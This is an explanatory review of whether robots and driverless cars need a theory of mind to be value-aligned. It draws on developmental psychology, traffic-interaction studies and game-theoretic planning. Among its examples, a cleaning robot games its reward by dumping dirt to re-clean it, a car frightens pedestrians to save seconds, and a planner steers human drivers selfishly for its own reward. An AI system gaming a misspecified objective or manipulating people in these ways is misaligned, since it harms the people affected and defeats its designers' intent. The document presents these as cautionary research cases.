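# Theory of Mind as a Requirement for Value Alignment in Robots and Autonomous Vehicles

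## What theory of mind and value alignment mean

Theory of mind, a concept from psychology, is the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and intentions to others and to use them to explain and predict what they do. Value alignment, a concept from artificial intelligence, means making a machine's objective, and so its behaviour, match what the people it serves or affects want. Some researchers now argue that a robot or driverless car cannot act as people want unless it models them as agents who choose their actions based on goals and beliefs. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, Dragan (2017) argues that robots that work around people will need a theory of mind, just as robots already plan with a theory of physics. The review article *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* argues that cars in particular will have to infer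 the mental states of drivers and pedestrians to predict what they will do.

How strong a claim this is depends on what the two terms mean, and neither is as settled as it sounds.

### Theory of mind

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They meant by it that an individual "imputes mental states to himself and others". They called this a theory because nobody can observe a belief or a purpose directly, so people must infer it, and because these inferences, taken together, yield predictions about behaviour. They did not require the theory to be complete, or even accurate.

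Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had lived in the laboratory since infancy. She watched thirty-second films of a caged man trying to reach bananas that, for example, hung too high or lay outside the bars. The trainer paused each film in its last few seconds, gave her two photographs and left the room. One photograph showed the man solving his problem, such as by stepping onto a box. Sarah chose it in 21 of 24 trials, and all three of her mistakes were on the same problem, which involved a box weighed down with cement blocks. She did as well on problems that didn't involve food. She picked a key for a man locked in a cage and a burning paper wick for a man shivering beside a heater that wasn't working. When Premack and Woodruff had her choose among intact, twisted and broken keys, and among similar variants for the other problems, she made one mistake in twelve choices.

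Premack and Woodruff concluded that Sarah believed the man wanted something and knew how to get it. They also took seriously the possibility that she had seen enough similar scenes to recognise an unfinished sequence and simply picked the picture that completed it, which would not require any idea of what the man wanted. They granted that such habits may well govern familiar situations but doubted that they could extend to new ones. This kind of explanation has persisted. *Chimpanzee minds* describes a "behavioural abstraction hypothesis", under which a chimpanzee that has learned to recognise a threat display (pursed lips, bristling hair) can expect a charge and adjust its behaviour. Whether it also thinks of the other animal as having a mental state is a separate question.

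A better test needs a case in which attributing a belief and merely knowing the facts lead to different predictions. False beliefs provide one. In the version Malle describes in *Theory of Mind*, a child follows a picture story in which Sally puts her ball in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to a box. The child must predict where Sally will look first when she comes back. A child who predicts from the facts will say "the box", while one who predicts from Sally's belief will say "the basket". As Bloom and German (2000) explain the reasoning, a correct answer shows the child understands that Sally's mental state, rather than the state of the world, causes her action.

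Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the test in 1983, using two such stories. According to their summary, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Forgetting explains little of this, since the four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the object's first location in only about a fifth of cases. Children who passed could also use the character's false belief to predict his actions. When told that he wanted to deceive a rival or help a friend, they correctly predicted 85% of the time where he would send that person. Failure is harder to interpret than success because, as Bloom and German point out, a child must follow two characters and remember two locations, and may fail at that while knowing that beliefs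 can be false.

Passing the test shows one of three levels of attribution, each requiring a richer model of the other person than the last. The simplest is attributing goals, along with some sense of what the other person can see. Rakoczy (2022), in a review of the research on children, dates this level to about nine months. In experiments, infants of that age watch a shape on a screen follow a path to an object. If the shape keeps following that path after it has stopped leading to the object, the infants look longer, apparently surprised.

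Children next learn to attribute beliefs that may be false, which Rakoczy places at around four years. Some researchers have reported signs of this ability in infants, mostly from where they look and for how long, but many attempts to repeat those findings have failed. According to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, apes understand what others desire and whether others know something, but whether they understand false belief remains doubtful. Sarah's results do not show this ability either. When Premack and Woodruff tested whether she would expect a young child to know less than an adult, she chose the correct solution equally often for both, and they later realised that a child of four and a half could have done every task.

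The most demanding level of theory of mind is attributing beliefs about other people's beliefs and intentions, as in "Mary knows that John thinks he will win." This ability keeps developing into adulthood, and Premack and Woodruff estimated that people can comfortably handle at most about four such steps.

A roadside example illustrates the differences between the grades. A woman stands at the kerb behind a parked van. She wants to cross without being hit. A driver who attributes only these goals to her will expect her to wait, because a car is coming. But the van hides the car and she believes the road is empty, so a driver who attributes that false belief to her will expect her to step out. Now suppose the van is gone. She has seen the car and thinks its driver intends to let her go first. Her next move depends on her belief about the driver's intention, so a driver who does not plan to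 let her go first needs to recognise that belief.

### Value alignment

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) defines the value-alignment problem as ensuring that the objectives of intelligent systems match those of their human users. "Objective" has a technical sense here. The designer of a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, and the robot tries to maximize the total over time. This produces a policy, a rule for which action to take in each situation. The designer chooses the reward function but may not foresee the policy that results from it.

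*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes an example from a well-known textbook of a reward function that seems reasonable but is wrong. If a robot earns reward for the act of cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again repeatedly. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward at the first step and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the floor has one patch of dirt, worth one point each time the robot picks it up. A robot that cleans the patch and stops earns 1. A robot that keeps dumping and cleaning scores on every second step, for a total of 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 and so on, or about 5.3. Dumping earns more, so a robot working exactly as designed will do it. If the designer instead awards a point for every step on which the floor is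 clean, stopping earns 10 and dumping still earns 5.3, so the robot stops. But the new rule also rewards the robot for shutting children out of the kitchen, because that keeps the floor clean.

The same thing can happen with a car. Suppose its reward function subtracts one point for each second of the journey and a thousand for each collision. If the car predicts that people on a crossing will jump back, it can drive at them to save seconds without incurring a penalty, because the designer forgot to penalize frightening them. The car example also involves more than one person's wants. Dragan notes that a car shares its passenger's objective but not that of the other drivers, who have their own destinations and sometimes compete with it for the same stretch of road. The car serves its passenger and affects the other drivers, so aligning it with those drivers cannot mean taking each of them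 where they want to go.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place, which risks reducing something complex and cultural to a series of binary choices. Other papers take a broader view. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) includes ethical principles along with human values, and *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) treats alignment as an iterative, two-way process between people and machines, with no fixed target. Work that links alignment to theory of mind mostly keeps to the narrower sense of values as preferences. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) treats values as psychological facts and says readers may substitute "desire" or "preference"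 for the term.

### The argument from one to the other

The case for a machine theory of mind has four premises and a conclusion. Dragan's paper contains all of them, though not in this form.

1. People act on goals and beliefs, and they react to what the machine does.
2. A machine that ignores this will act badly among them.
3. People cannot write down in full what they want, so the machine must infer it from what they do, say and specify.
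4. That inference needs assumptions about how minds produce behaviour.
5. Therefore an aligned machine needs a theory of mind.

The first two premises rest on Dragan's point that people, unlike obstacles such as traffic cones, react to what a car does. For example, a driver brakes when another car starts to merge in front of them.

For the third, Fisac's short essay *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, which shares its title with the paper, gives the example of asking a robot to "help me make a sandwich". The robot must work out which sandwich to make, which part of the job to take on, and how far to keep the knife from the user's face, which nobody would think to mention. Watching people does not fill every gap either, because they care about far more than they ever get to show. De Font-Reaulx, for example, would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, but has never had occasion to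 show this by running away from one.

The fourth premise is the least obvious. De Font-Reaulx illustrates it with Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains it. The action is the same in both cases, so observing it alone cannot show which explanation is true. An observer who already knows that Ben hates anchovies can conclude that he has made a mistake, but only by assuming that people reach for what they believe will get them what they want. An assumption of this kind, which lets a machine predict a person's actions from their situation and wants, or infer the situation and wants from the actions, is a human model. Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard technique for inferring a reward function from behaviour, requires one.

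The conclusion is broader than what either pair of premises supports alone. Premises 1 and 2 concern anyone near the machine and, if true, support the claim that a car needs a theory of mind to drive safely. Premises 3 and 4 concern the people whose wishes the machine is supposed to carry out, and they support the claim that a machine needs a theory of mind to learn values. Either claim could be true even if the other is false. For example, a car might predict every pedestrian correctly without knowing whether its passenger prefers an early arrival or a smoother ride. A robot that never leaves a private kitchen might learn its owner's tastes in detail but be useless at a crossroads. Even if a machine needs a theory of mind for both purposes, having one may not be enough to make it aligned.

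Writers on the subject often conflate these claims, and they differ in how much they assert. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* calls the inference of mental states a prerequisite for integrating AI into society. Fisac and colleagues say that a meaningful solution to value alignment must include models of human cognition, and they expect researchers to learn something about aligning far more capable systems from robots that coordinate better with their users. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues more cautiously for the "usefulness" of theory of mind to alignment and safety, which does not imply that alignment requires it.

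The four premises leave open whether the machine's model of a person has to be explicit. An engineer can build a machine that represents goals and beliefs separately and reasons from them to actions, or train a black-box predictor, which learns from data to output what people will do next and has no built-in representation of goals or beliefs. Dragan allows that a robot's theory of physics may be either an equation or something the robot has learned, and the same might be true of its theory of mind. The disagreement over Sarah was similarly about whether she attributed a purpose to the man or had learned what usually comes next. Cuzzolin favors attributing mental states. He argues that pattern recognition can predict a person's path without explaining it, and that only a theory of mind has the potential to cope with rare situations. But he concedes that if a machine builds its theory of mind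 from observations, it is unclear how the theory could make up for observations the machine never had.

Whether a theory of mind is enough is also an open question. Rakoczy observes that children who are better at it are also better liars, and that some playground bullies may rely on it. An AI with good intentions would still face difficulties. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who values smoking only because of a false belief that it does almost no harm. An AI with an accurate model of this person would know about the desire, the mistaken belief behind it, and what the person would want if the belief were corrected. De Font-Reaulx does not decide whether the AI should help the person smoke.

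## How drivers and pedestrians read one another

The first premise of the argument, that people act on goals and beliefs and react to what a machine does, is easiest to examine on roads where everyone is human. People there sometimes misread one another, though journalists who write about driverless cars tend to assume that such roads work because people read one another's minds. Axios, in *Self-driving cars need to be better mind readers* (2019), wrote that the cars lack "the ability to know what's going on inside someone else's head". When one of Google's self-driving cars collided with a bus, its test driver had expected the bus to slow or stop. Google supposed that the bus driver had expected the car to stay put, and remarked that human drivers misunderstand one another like this every day. A vision researcher at Harvard argued in Slate (2016) that the collision showed the cars lack people's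 "intuitive fluency" in such negotiations, but the human test driver had misread the bus too.

If driving is mind-reading, road users should look for signs of what others have seen and intend to do, as well as everyone's position and speed. Eye contact is the obvious candidate. Popular Science's *What will it take for humans to trust self-driving cars?* describes pedestrians who catch a driver's eye before stepping into the road and think, "He sees me, so I'm safe".

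### Gestures, glances and moving cars

Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, studied how often drivers and pedestrians communicate explicitly. In November and December 2017 they sent observers to six places where pedestrians cross without traffic lights: a junction in Leeds, a junction in Athens and four sites in Munich, one of them a zebra crossing. The speed limit was generally 50 km/h. At each site one observer watched the pedestrian and another watched the driver, then they filled in a checklist together. They recorded 701 cases in which a pedestrian and a vehicle reached the same stretch of road at about the same time.

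No driver honked, and two flashed their headlights. Drivers gestured in 19 (4%) of the 475 cases with a record of their hands. Pedestrians gestured about as rarely, in 38 of 700 cases, but 89% of them turned to look at the approaching vehicle.

Eye contact was harder to count, and the observers dropped it from their checklist after a trial run because they could not tell when it had happened. The evidence therefore comes from what pedestrians told a researcher after crossing. Of the 144 people questioned, 27% said they had used eye contact to show that they meant to cross, and 27% said the driver had looked back. About half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had relied on the vehicle, mainly its speed and distance, and had used no information from the driver. These answers cover only what people noticed themselves doing, and Lee and colleagues expect more gesturing on slower roads and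 in stand-offs at close range. Still, most of these pedestrians crossed without reporting any eye contact, although driving handbooks in California and Arizona tell pedestrians to make it with drivers.

Researchers distinguish explicit communication, such as a wave or a flash of the headlights, from implicit communication, in which a person's movement along the road also informs others. Lee and colleagues found that explicit communication is rare, which counts against the idea that road users depend on faces and hands. They did not measure how people interpret implicit communication. Road users may still make inferences about minds, because a braking car can be as good a clue to its driver's intentions as a nod.

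Movement signals a driver's intentions partly because it involves giving something up. A driver who slows down loses time, so slowing is a reason to think the driver will give way. A driver who creeps forward at a junction claims the space by making it harder for others to go first. A driver who leaves a gap in a queue gives up a few metres, and someone waiting to drive out of a side road can take the gap as an offer. Drivers also exaggerate their movements. Some brake harder than they need to and stop well short of a pedestrian, which encourages the pedestrian to cross, and others speed up when they don't intend to yield.

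All of these movements are ambiguous, however. At the Leeds junction, the observers recorded 59 of 200 vehicles slowing for the pedestrian and 116 slowing for other traffic, so a pedestrian who took every slowing car as an invitation to cross would often have been wrong. According to the University of Leeds' *Making self-driving cars human-friendly*, pedestrians often feel unsure whether a car is giving way and wait until it has almost stopped. Explicit signals are not necessarily clearer. In an earlier experiment that Lee and colleagues describe, people rated the same combination of pulsing light and fast sound as the best way for a vehicle to convey both "I am giving way" and "I will start moving".

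### Agreeing without talking

*Negotiating the traffic* (Chater, Misyak and colleagues, 2019) discusses a case in which two drivers must settle who goes first. Driver A has to pull into the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction while driver C approaches in that lane. Each would rather the other waited, but they crash if both go and get stuck if both wait. Game theorists call this a game of chicken.

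Chater and colleagues propose that when two drivers meet, each asks what they would have agreed to if they could have talked, and then does that. They call this virtual bargaining. They argue that predicting the other driver's action and then choosing the best response is circular, because what one driver does depends on what they expect the other to do, which depends on what the other expects them to do, and so on without end. They also doubt that a fixed list of rules would help much, because situations vary too widely.

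For example, suppose A needs four seconds in the oncoming lane to get round the obstruction. If C is seven seconds away, A can go first without slowing C down, whereas waiting would delay A by at least seven seconds. C would have no reason to object, so A goes and C keeps the same speed. If C is two seconds away, A can go first only by forcing C to brake hard, while waiting would delay A very little, so they would agree that C goes first. If C is about four seconds away, the burdens on the two drivers are closer to equal, and they would probably fall back on the convention that whoever stays in lane has priority.

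The procedure works only if both drivers reach the same answer, and each has little information to go on. C may be speeding up or signalling left. If C is signalling left, the answer depends on the layout of the road. If there is a turning directly opposite the obstruction, C is heading for the space A needs, and A should wait. If there is a driveway before the obstruction, C will be out of the way, and A can go. If there are both, A cannot be sure. A headlight flash is even more ambiguous. In Warwick Business School's *Autonomous cars may be safest on their own roads*, Chater points out that a flash can mean "go", "hello" or "watch out", or that something is wrong with the other car, or that its driver is angry.

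Virtual bargaining explains how people could coordinate without an endless regress, but Chater and colleagues propose it as a research programme and have no data on real drivers. The reasoning is also demanding, because each driver has only a second or two to work from what both know about each other's goals and beliefs. Other researchers doubt that road users need a joint point of view. In *Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users*, Bitar, Solernou Crusat and Watling note that most models of road communication give all road users shared goals. They instead explore a non-cooperative game in which cooperation can emerge among self-interested players.

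### A model that predicts who goes first

Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023) give a more detailed account, supported by data, in *Explaining human interactions on the road*. They built a series of computer models, from simple to complex, to find out which psychological assumptions were needed to reproduce five known behaviors of drivers and pedestrians.

| Behaviour | What happens | What the model needed |
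|---|---|---|
| Early yield acceptance | The pedestrian starts crossing before a yielding car has stopped | Looking half a second ahead |
| Yield acceptance hesitation | The pedestrian slows before crossing in front of a yielding car | Looking half a second ahead |
| Short-stopping | The driver brakes more than necessary, which encourages the pedestrian to cross | Looking further ahead and estimating how the pedestrian will respond |
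| Priority assertion | The driver speeds up when not giving way | The same, though the effect was weaker than in real drivers |
| Gap acceptance hesitation | The pedestrian slows before crossing in front of a car that is not yielding | Uncertain perception of the car's position and speed |

In the simplest model, each simulated person scores every available action by where it will lead in half a second. Progress scores well, while discomfort, breaking a priority rule and being on a collision course score badly. The fuller models add what Markkula and colleagues call a theory of mind. Since one party or the other must pass first, the simulated driver estimates how likely the pedestrian is to choose each order. The value of an action a is then

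V(a) = P(b₁|a) × V(a|b₁) + P(b₂|a) × V(a|b₂),

where b₁ and b₂ are the two things the pedestrian might do, P(b₁|a) is the probability of b₁ if the driver does a, and V(a|b₁) is what a is worth to the driver in that case.

Short-stopping relies on the fact that these probabilities can change with the driver's action, a. Suppose a driver is already braking just enough to let a pedestrian cross. Again with invented numbers, the outcome is worth 0.6 to the driver if the pedestrian goes and −0.4 if they both end up waiting, and the two are equally likely. Braking just enough is then worth 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. Braking harder wastes time, which lowers the value of the good outcome to 0.5, but it makes the pedestrian 80% likely to go. It is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.32, so the driver brakes harder. A driver who ignored the effect on the pedestrian would leave the probability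 at 0.5, calculate only 0.05 for braking harder, and keep braking just enough.

Adding this estimate to the half-second model did not produce short-stopping. The driver's braking barely changes what the pedestrian stands to gain over so short a time, so the simulated driver had no reason to exaggerate the braking. Short-stopping appeared only when the simulated people also considered the longer future.

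The pedestrian hesitates in front of a car that isn't yielding for a less social reason. People judge a car's arrival time imperfectly, and they are as likely to guess too early as too late. Only guessing too late is dangerous, because a car that arrives sooner than expected may kill them. The simulated pedestrians therefore tended to slow down, and those who did cross hurried.

Markkula and colleagues then tested the models against human behavior. In the first experiment, 60 participants in a virtual-reality room decided when to cross between approaching cars, over 7,200 trials. When a car yielded, crossings fell into two clusters, one early and one when the car had nearly stopped. Only models with two further components predicted both clusters. One component combines uncertain observations of the car into a running estimate, and the other delays action until the accumulated evidence for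 acting passes a threshold. In the second experiment, 32 pairs of people met as driver and pedestrian in linked simulators, 1,280 times in total. Who went first depended on how far away the car was and whether there was a zebra crossing, and the best model predicted both effects well. Markkula and colleagues had not fitted it to either set of results, which makes this better evidence for the model than a close fit would have been. One fault is that in some versions the simulated people stopped and never started moving again.

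The "theory of mind" in this model is modest, attributing to the other person only an interest in moving along the road and an intention to go first or second. These are goals, the simplest level of attribution described earlier, and attributing them is much simpler than attributing false beliefs.

### Is any of this mind-reading?

Markkula and colleagues concede that rules of thumb in the brain might also explain the same data. These rules would link what people see directly to what they do, "perhaps without any internal representation at all". They add that such rules would have to be very complex to produce the same behaviour.

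Existing research can partly explain how drivers and pedestrians read one another without appealing to mind-reading. Wann's *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance* reviews research on how people steer and avoid collisions using visual patterns such as looming, the growth of an object's image as it approaches. Dividing the size of the image by the rate at which it is growing gives roughly the time left before contact. For example, a car whose image spans two degrees and is growing by half a degree per second will arrive in about four seconds. A pedestrian can use this information without considering what the driver is thinking.

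Norms explain much more. At the zebra crossing in Munich, where pedestrians have priority, 39 of 71 drivers stopped for the pedestrian Lee and colleagues were observing. None of 25 drivers stopped at another spot in the city where pedestrians crossed without right of way. The two roads also differed in other ways, but drivers are unlikely to have understood pedestrians' wishes better at the zebra crossing, since the pedestrians wanted the same thing in both places.

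The psychologist Cecilia Heyes uses the term "submentalizing" for general-purpose processes, such as shifts of attention, that produce the same behaviour as mind-reading without representing any mental state. In one widely used experiment, people are slower to count the dots in front of them when a figure on the screen can see only some of those dots, as if they automatically registered what it sees. Heyes and her colleagues found the same delay when they replaced the figure with an arrow. A driver's response to a pedestrian's turned head might likewise depend more on the direction the head points than on any thought about what the pedestrian can see.

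The philosopher Shaun Gallagher raises a different objection with his interaction theory. He argues that in most encounters, people perceive others' intentions in their movements and surroundings and respond as participants, rather than observing behaviour and inferring a hidden cause. On this view, a pedestrian would simply see that the car is letting her go.

Elmadagli and Renoux (2026), in *Theory of Whose Mind?*, go further and ask researchers who study how people interact with robots to abandon the concept. They call it neuronormative because it treats one kind of mind as the standard for all. Much of the research on theory of mind grew out of the claim that autistic people lack it. They argue that this reasoning is circular, since psychologists define the ability by its supposed absence in some children and then cite that absence as proof that it exists. They also point out that many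 autistic people pass false-belief tests, and that parents and teachers do not rate higher scorers as better adjusted socially. They draw on what the autistic scholar Damian Milton called the double-empathy problem, in which autistic and non-autistic people find each other equally hard to understand, but researchers have attributed the difficulty only to autistic people. More broadly, they argue that "nobody can" read minds, because people judge others partly from their own experience and judge less accurately the more their lives differ.

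That last point matters for driving. In Popular Science, the psychologist Azim Shariff explains that we know how other people will act because we know how we would act ourselves. If so, drivers should be worst at predicting the people least like them, such as a small child or someone who moves or looks around in an unfamiliar way. But this argument implies only that people often misread minds, and misreading a mind still involves attributing something to it. The double-empathy research depends on such attribution, because it finds that non-autistic people misinterpret autistic people's mental states. Elmadagli and Renoux also accept that robots need to track false beliefs and take people's perspectives to work with them. They want to keep these abilities but drop the name "theory of mind" and the assumptions about whose mind is normal.

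Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, defend mind-reading but give up much of the traditional picture. They accept that many social abilities do not require mind-reading, and they doubt that success consists in accurately identifying what is in someone's head, because any behaviour is compatible with countless beliefs. Even in a false-belief story like Sally's, the character might know where the other person usually puts things and look there first. People agree on the expected answer because years of dealing with one another have taught them to fill in the background the same way. On this account, a good mind-reader comes up with the interpretation that a group of people, including the person being interpreted, would settle on if they discussed it. Apperly and colleagues call this coordination, and they cite Chater's work on virtual bargaining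 as a related form of reasoning from the group's point of view.

There is some evidence that reading other people is a skill, and that people vary in it. One test used stories that young adults from varied backgrounds had written about their own lives, and the writers decided which answers were right. The 2,612 adolescents and adults who took it did better on stories by people who resembled them, but resemblance affected the best performers least. These results fit Elmadagli and Renoux's complaint about bias, but they also suggest that some people largely overcome it.

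The account suits traffic well in one respect. A flash of the headlights means "go" only where people take it to mean that, and nobody could discover its meaning by studying one driver, however closely. But agreement is a less reassuring standard of success in traffic than in conversation, because a driver may attribute to a pedestrian the same intention that every bystander would and still hit her if she intended something else.

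None of these critics denies the first premise, which is only that road users have goals and beliefs and react to one another. What they dispute is how people do this, which affects what a machine would have to copy. Settling the dispute would require cases where the visible movements and the norms support one prediction about what a person will do and the person's beliefs support a different one.

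Drivers seem to need theory of mind when a pedestrian has plainly not seen the car. Suppose she walks towards the kerb at an ordinary pace, looking at her phone. The car has priority, so a driver relying on the norm would expect her to stop, and her pace is consistent with that. A driver who realises that she doesn't know about the car will brake. A sceptic can reply that drivers can see her bowed head and have learned from experience that people with bowed heads walk into the road. Lee and colleagues recorded 77 pedestrians who did not look towards the approaching vehicle, but their published counts do not show whether drivers slowed more for them. Even if drivers did, they could have been either inferring what the pedestrians knew or responding to a learned visual cue.

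The sceptic would find it harder to explain how a driver responds to a pedestrian who is looking straight at the car but has a mistaken belief about it. Suppose a driver notices that the car's left indicator has been on since the last corner. A pedestrian ahead is watching the car and has begun to step off the kerb. The car has priority and isn't slowing, so the usual cues all suggest that she will step back. The driver brakes anyway, reasoning that she must think the car is about to turn. Someone who had met this situation often enough could have learned to brake without considering what she believes. Most drivers have not, and the mentalist's case rests on their braking the first time they meet it. Premack and Woodruff defended their reading of Sarah's choices in much the same way. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Markkula and colleagues tested drivers this way.

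## People as obstacles and people as agents who react

The second premise of the argument is that a machine will act badly among people if it ignores their goals and their reactions to it. Dragan, in *The future of AI needs to have more people in it*, complains that driverless cars ignore both, treating pedestrians and human-driven vehicles as moving obstacles to avoid, just like rolling balls and plastic bags in the wind. Unlike a ball carried by its momentum, people act on decisions.

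A car's software treats people as agents who react, rather than as obstacles, if its forecasts of what they will do change with the car's own plans.

### From fixed forecasts to best responses

Let x stand for the situation on the road, u_R for the robot's actions over the next few seconds and u_H for the human's. A fixed forecast, written P(u_H | x), gives the probability of each thing the human might do in that situation. It does not depend on u_R, so the robot plans around the human's path as if its own actions could not change it. Even a forecast that includes a driver's goal, such as the exit she is heading for, can leave out any reaction to the robot.

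A conditional forecast, P(u_H | x, u_R), can differ for each plan the robot considers, so it captures how the robot's actions influence what people do. For example, a driver may hold her speed if the robot stays in its lane but slow down if it edges toward hers. But reacting does not by itself distinguish people from objects, since a plastic bag also swerves in the draught of a passing car. An engineer could use recordings to model both reactions without attributing a goal to the driver or the bag.

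A best-response model does attribute a goal. It gives the human a reward function, R_H, and predicts that she will choose whatever maximises it, given the robot's plan:

u_H*(u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x, u_R, u_H).

In this model, the person slows down because she would rather lose a second than hit the robot. The model also attributes a belief to her, but only a true one, since it assumes she knows what the robot is about to do. It therefore cannot represent a pedestrian who steps out because she has misread an indicator that was left on by mistake.

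Suppose a robot car needs to move into the next lane, where another car is coming up behind the gap. The robot assigns a penalty of 3 to waiting, 100 to a crash and 0 to a clean merge. If a fixed forecast gives a 0.9 probability that the other driver will hold her speed whatever the robot does, the expected penalty for merging is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the robot waits. If a conditional forecast gives a 0.98 probability that she will yield once the robot edges over, the expected penalty for merging is 0.02 × 100 = 2, so the robot merges. If that probability is 0.95, the expected penalty is 5 and the robot waits.

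The break-even point is 0.97, which leaves little room for error. A robot that forecasts 0.98 when the true probability is 0.95 will merge when it should wait, and will crash one time in twenty. The mistaken fixed forecast only made the robot late. A real car has more room for error because it can edge over, watch what the driver does and pull back, but it still has to judge how far it can safely go before she responds.

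Much of driving involves little interaction between road users. In *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) adopt a definition on which road users interact only when they might both be about to occupy the same space. They point out that a driver keeping to her lane on a motorway, or turning left on a protected green light, mostly reacts to the road. A fixed forecast of what other people will do may work well in those cases. The case for modelling people as agents who react therefore has to rest on situations such as merges, unprotected turns and crowded pavements.

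### Robots that freeze

Fixed forecasts fail most visibly in crowds. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, described the freezing robot problem, in which a robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe once the surroundings become complex enough, so the robot stops or makes needless detours. They argued that neither the individual predictions nor their uncertainty contributes much to the problem, even though a robot that is less certain about where people will go has more space to avoid.

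For example, a robot that needs 1.2 metres to pass may meet a row of people walking towards it with gaps of 0.8 metres between them. If the robot assumes that they will all keep walking straight, it will correctly calculate that it cannot get through. But if the two people nearest to it each step 0.2 metres aside, as people do for one another, the gap becomes wide enough. More precise measurements of where they would have walked without the robot would not reveal this. *Unfreezing the Robot* led to a longer study, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, which proposes that robots can avoid freezing if they anticipate human cooperation. The study develops a forecast in which people and the robot avoid one another.

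On roads, too, the main drawback of treating people as obstacles is that the vehicle gets stuck. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, concede that this approach is physically safe but object that it makes cars defensive and hard to read. Being hard to read can itself be dangerous. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, cite an analysis of crashes involving driverless cars in California, which found that 57% were human drivers hitting the driverless car from behind, many because it did something they had not expected.

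### Planning around a driver's response

The natural remedy is to treat driving as a game in which the car and the human driver each take account of the other. Dragan gives three reasons for not solving that game in full. First, the computation is intractable. Second, a game between players with different goals usually has many equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and the car could not determine which one the driver had in mind. Third, people do not solve games in ordinary tasks.

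Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, used the best-response model as a shortcut. Their method, often called nested planning, places one optimisation inside another:

1. Before the drive, the researchers estimate a typical driver's reward function from recorded driving, using inverse reinforcement learning.
2. On the road, the car takes a candidate plan for the next few moments.
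3. It computes the driver's best response to that plan, as if she could see the plan and took it as fixed.
4. It scores the plan and the response together by its own reward function.
5. It adjusts the plan in whatever direction raises the score, and repeats steps 3 to 5 until the score stops improving.
6. It carries out the first step of the plan, observes what the driver actually does and starts again.

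Step 5 is the hard one, because the car must work out how a small change in its plan would change the driver's response. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis that sets out the method in full, derives this from the fact that at her best response the driver has nothing to gain from any small adjustment. The slope of her reward is therefore zero there, and it has to stay zero as the car's plan shifts, which gives

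∂u_H*/∂u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ × ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R.

As a simple example, suppose the car intrudes into the driver's lane by an amount e and she brakes by an amount b. She dislikes both braking and braking too little for the intrusion, so her reward is −b² − (e − b)². The second derivative with respect to b is −4 and the mixed derivative with respect to b and e is 2, so the formula gives ½, meaning that she brakes half a unit more for each additional unit of intrusion. The car can weigh that braking against the other terms in its reward function.

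Planning with a model of how drivers react produces manoeuvres that nobody programmed. In a lane change described by Sadigh and colleagues, a car that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle merges behind her, while a car that models her response merges ahead, predicting that she will brake. At a four-way stop, the car that models the driver's response backs up slightly, which makes crossing safer for her and prompts her to go first.

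Sadigh tested whether people respond as the model predicts, using ten licensed drivers in a simple driving simulator. In some runs the car's reward function covered only its own progress and safety, and in others it included a bonus for a particular effect on the human. When the bonus was for slowing the driver down, the car cut in ahead and people drove significantly slower (p < 0.0001). When the bonus was for moving the driver left or right, the car straddled two lanes and people shifted into the third, in the rewarded direction. At the junction, significantly more people went first when the car had a reward for letting them (p < 0.0001). The drivers' movements did not match the model's predictions exactly, but they were always in the predicted direction.

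These results are good evidence that a car can use a rough model of a driver's goals to influence her, at least in a simulator with one driver at a time, but they don't show that she is better off. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) criticises nested planning on this point. It argues that because the car optimises only its own reward, it avoids collisions but otherwise behaves selfishly, unless the designer explicitly writes the desired human behaviour into that reward.

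A robot does not always need an accurate model of a person to work well with them. In an earlier experiment that Dragan describes, 234 people worked on route-planning puzzles with an on-screen robot. The robot assumed that its partner would follow the best joint plan, which people often failed to do. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed the plan after each of the person's moves than when it kept to its original plan, although its model of the person was just as wrong. Frequent replanning can make up for a good deal of misunderstanding, provided that the mistakes are not fatal before the next replan.

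### Drivers who do not follow

Nested planning treats the driver as a follower who accepts the car's plan as fixed and never tries to change it. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) defends this simplification as a way to stop the endless regress described earlier. But it can also make a car drive recklessly, as Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues found in simulation in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). When they let their car calculate how a driver would adapt to its whole planned path, its plan depended on her making room for a manoeuvre she could not yet see. The car tried to merge in front of her before it had finished overtaking, and the two cars collided.

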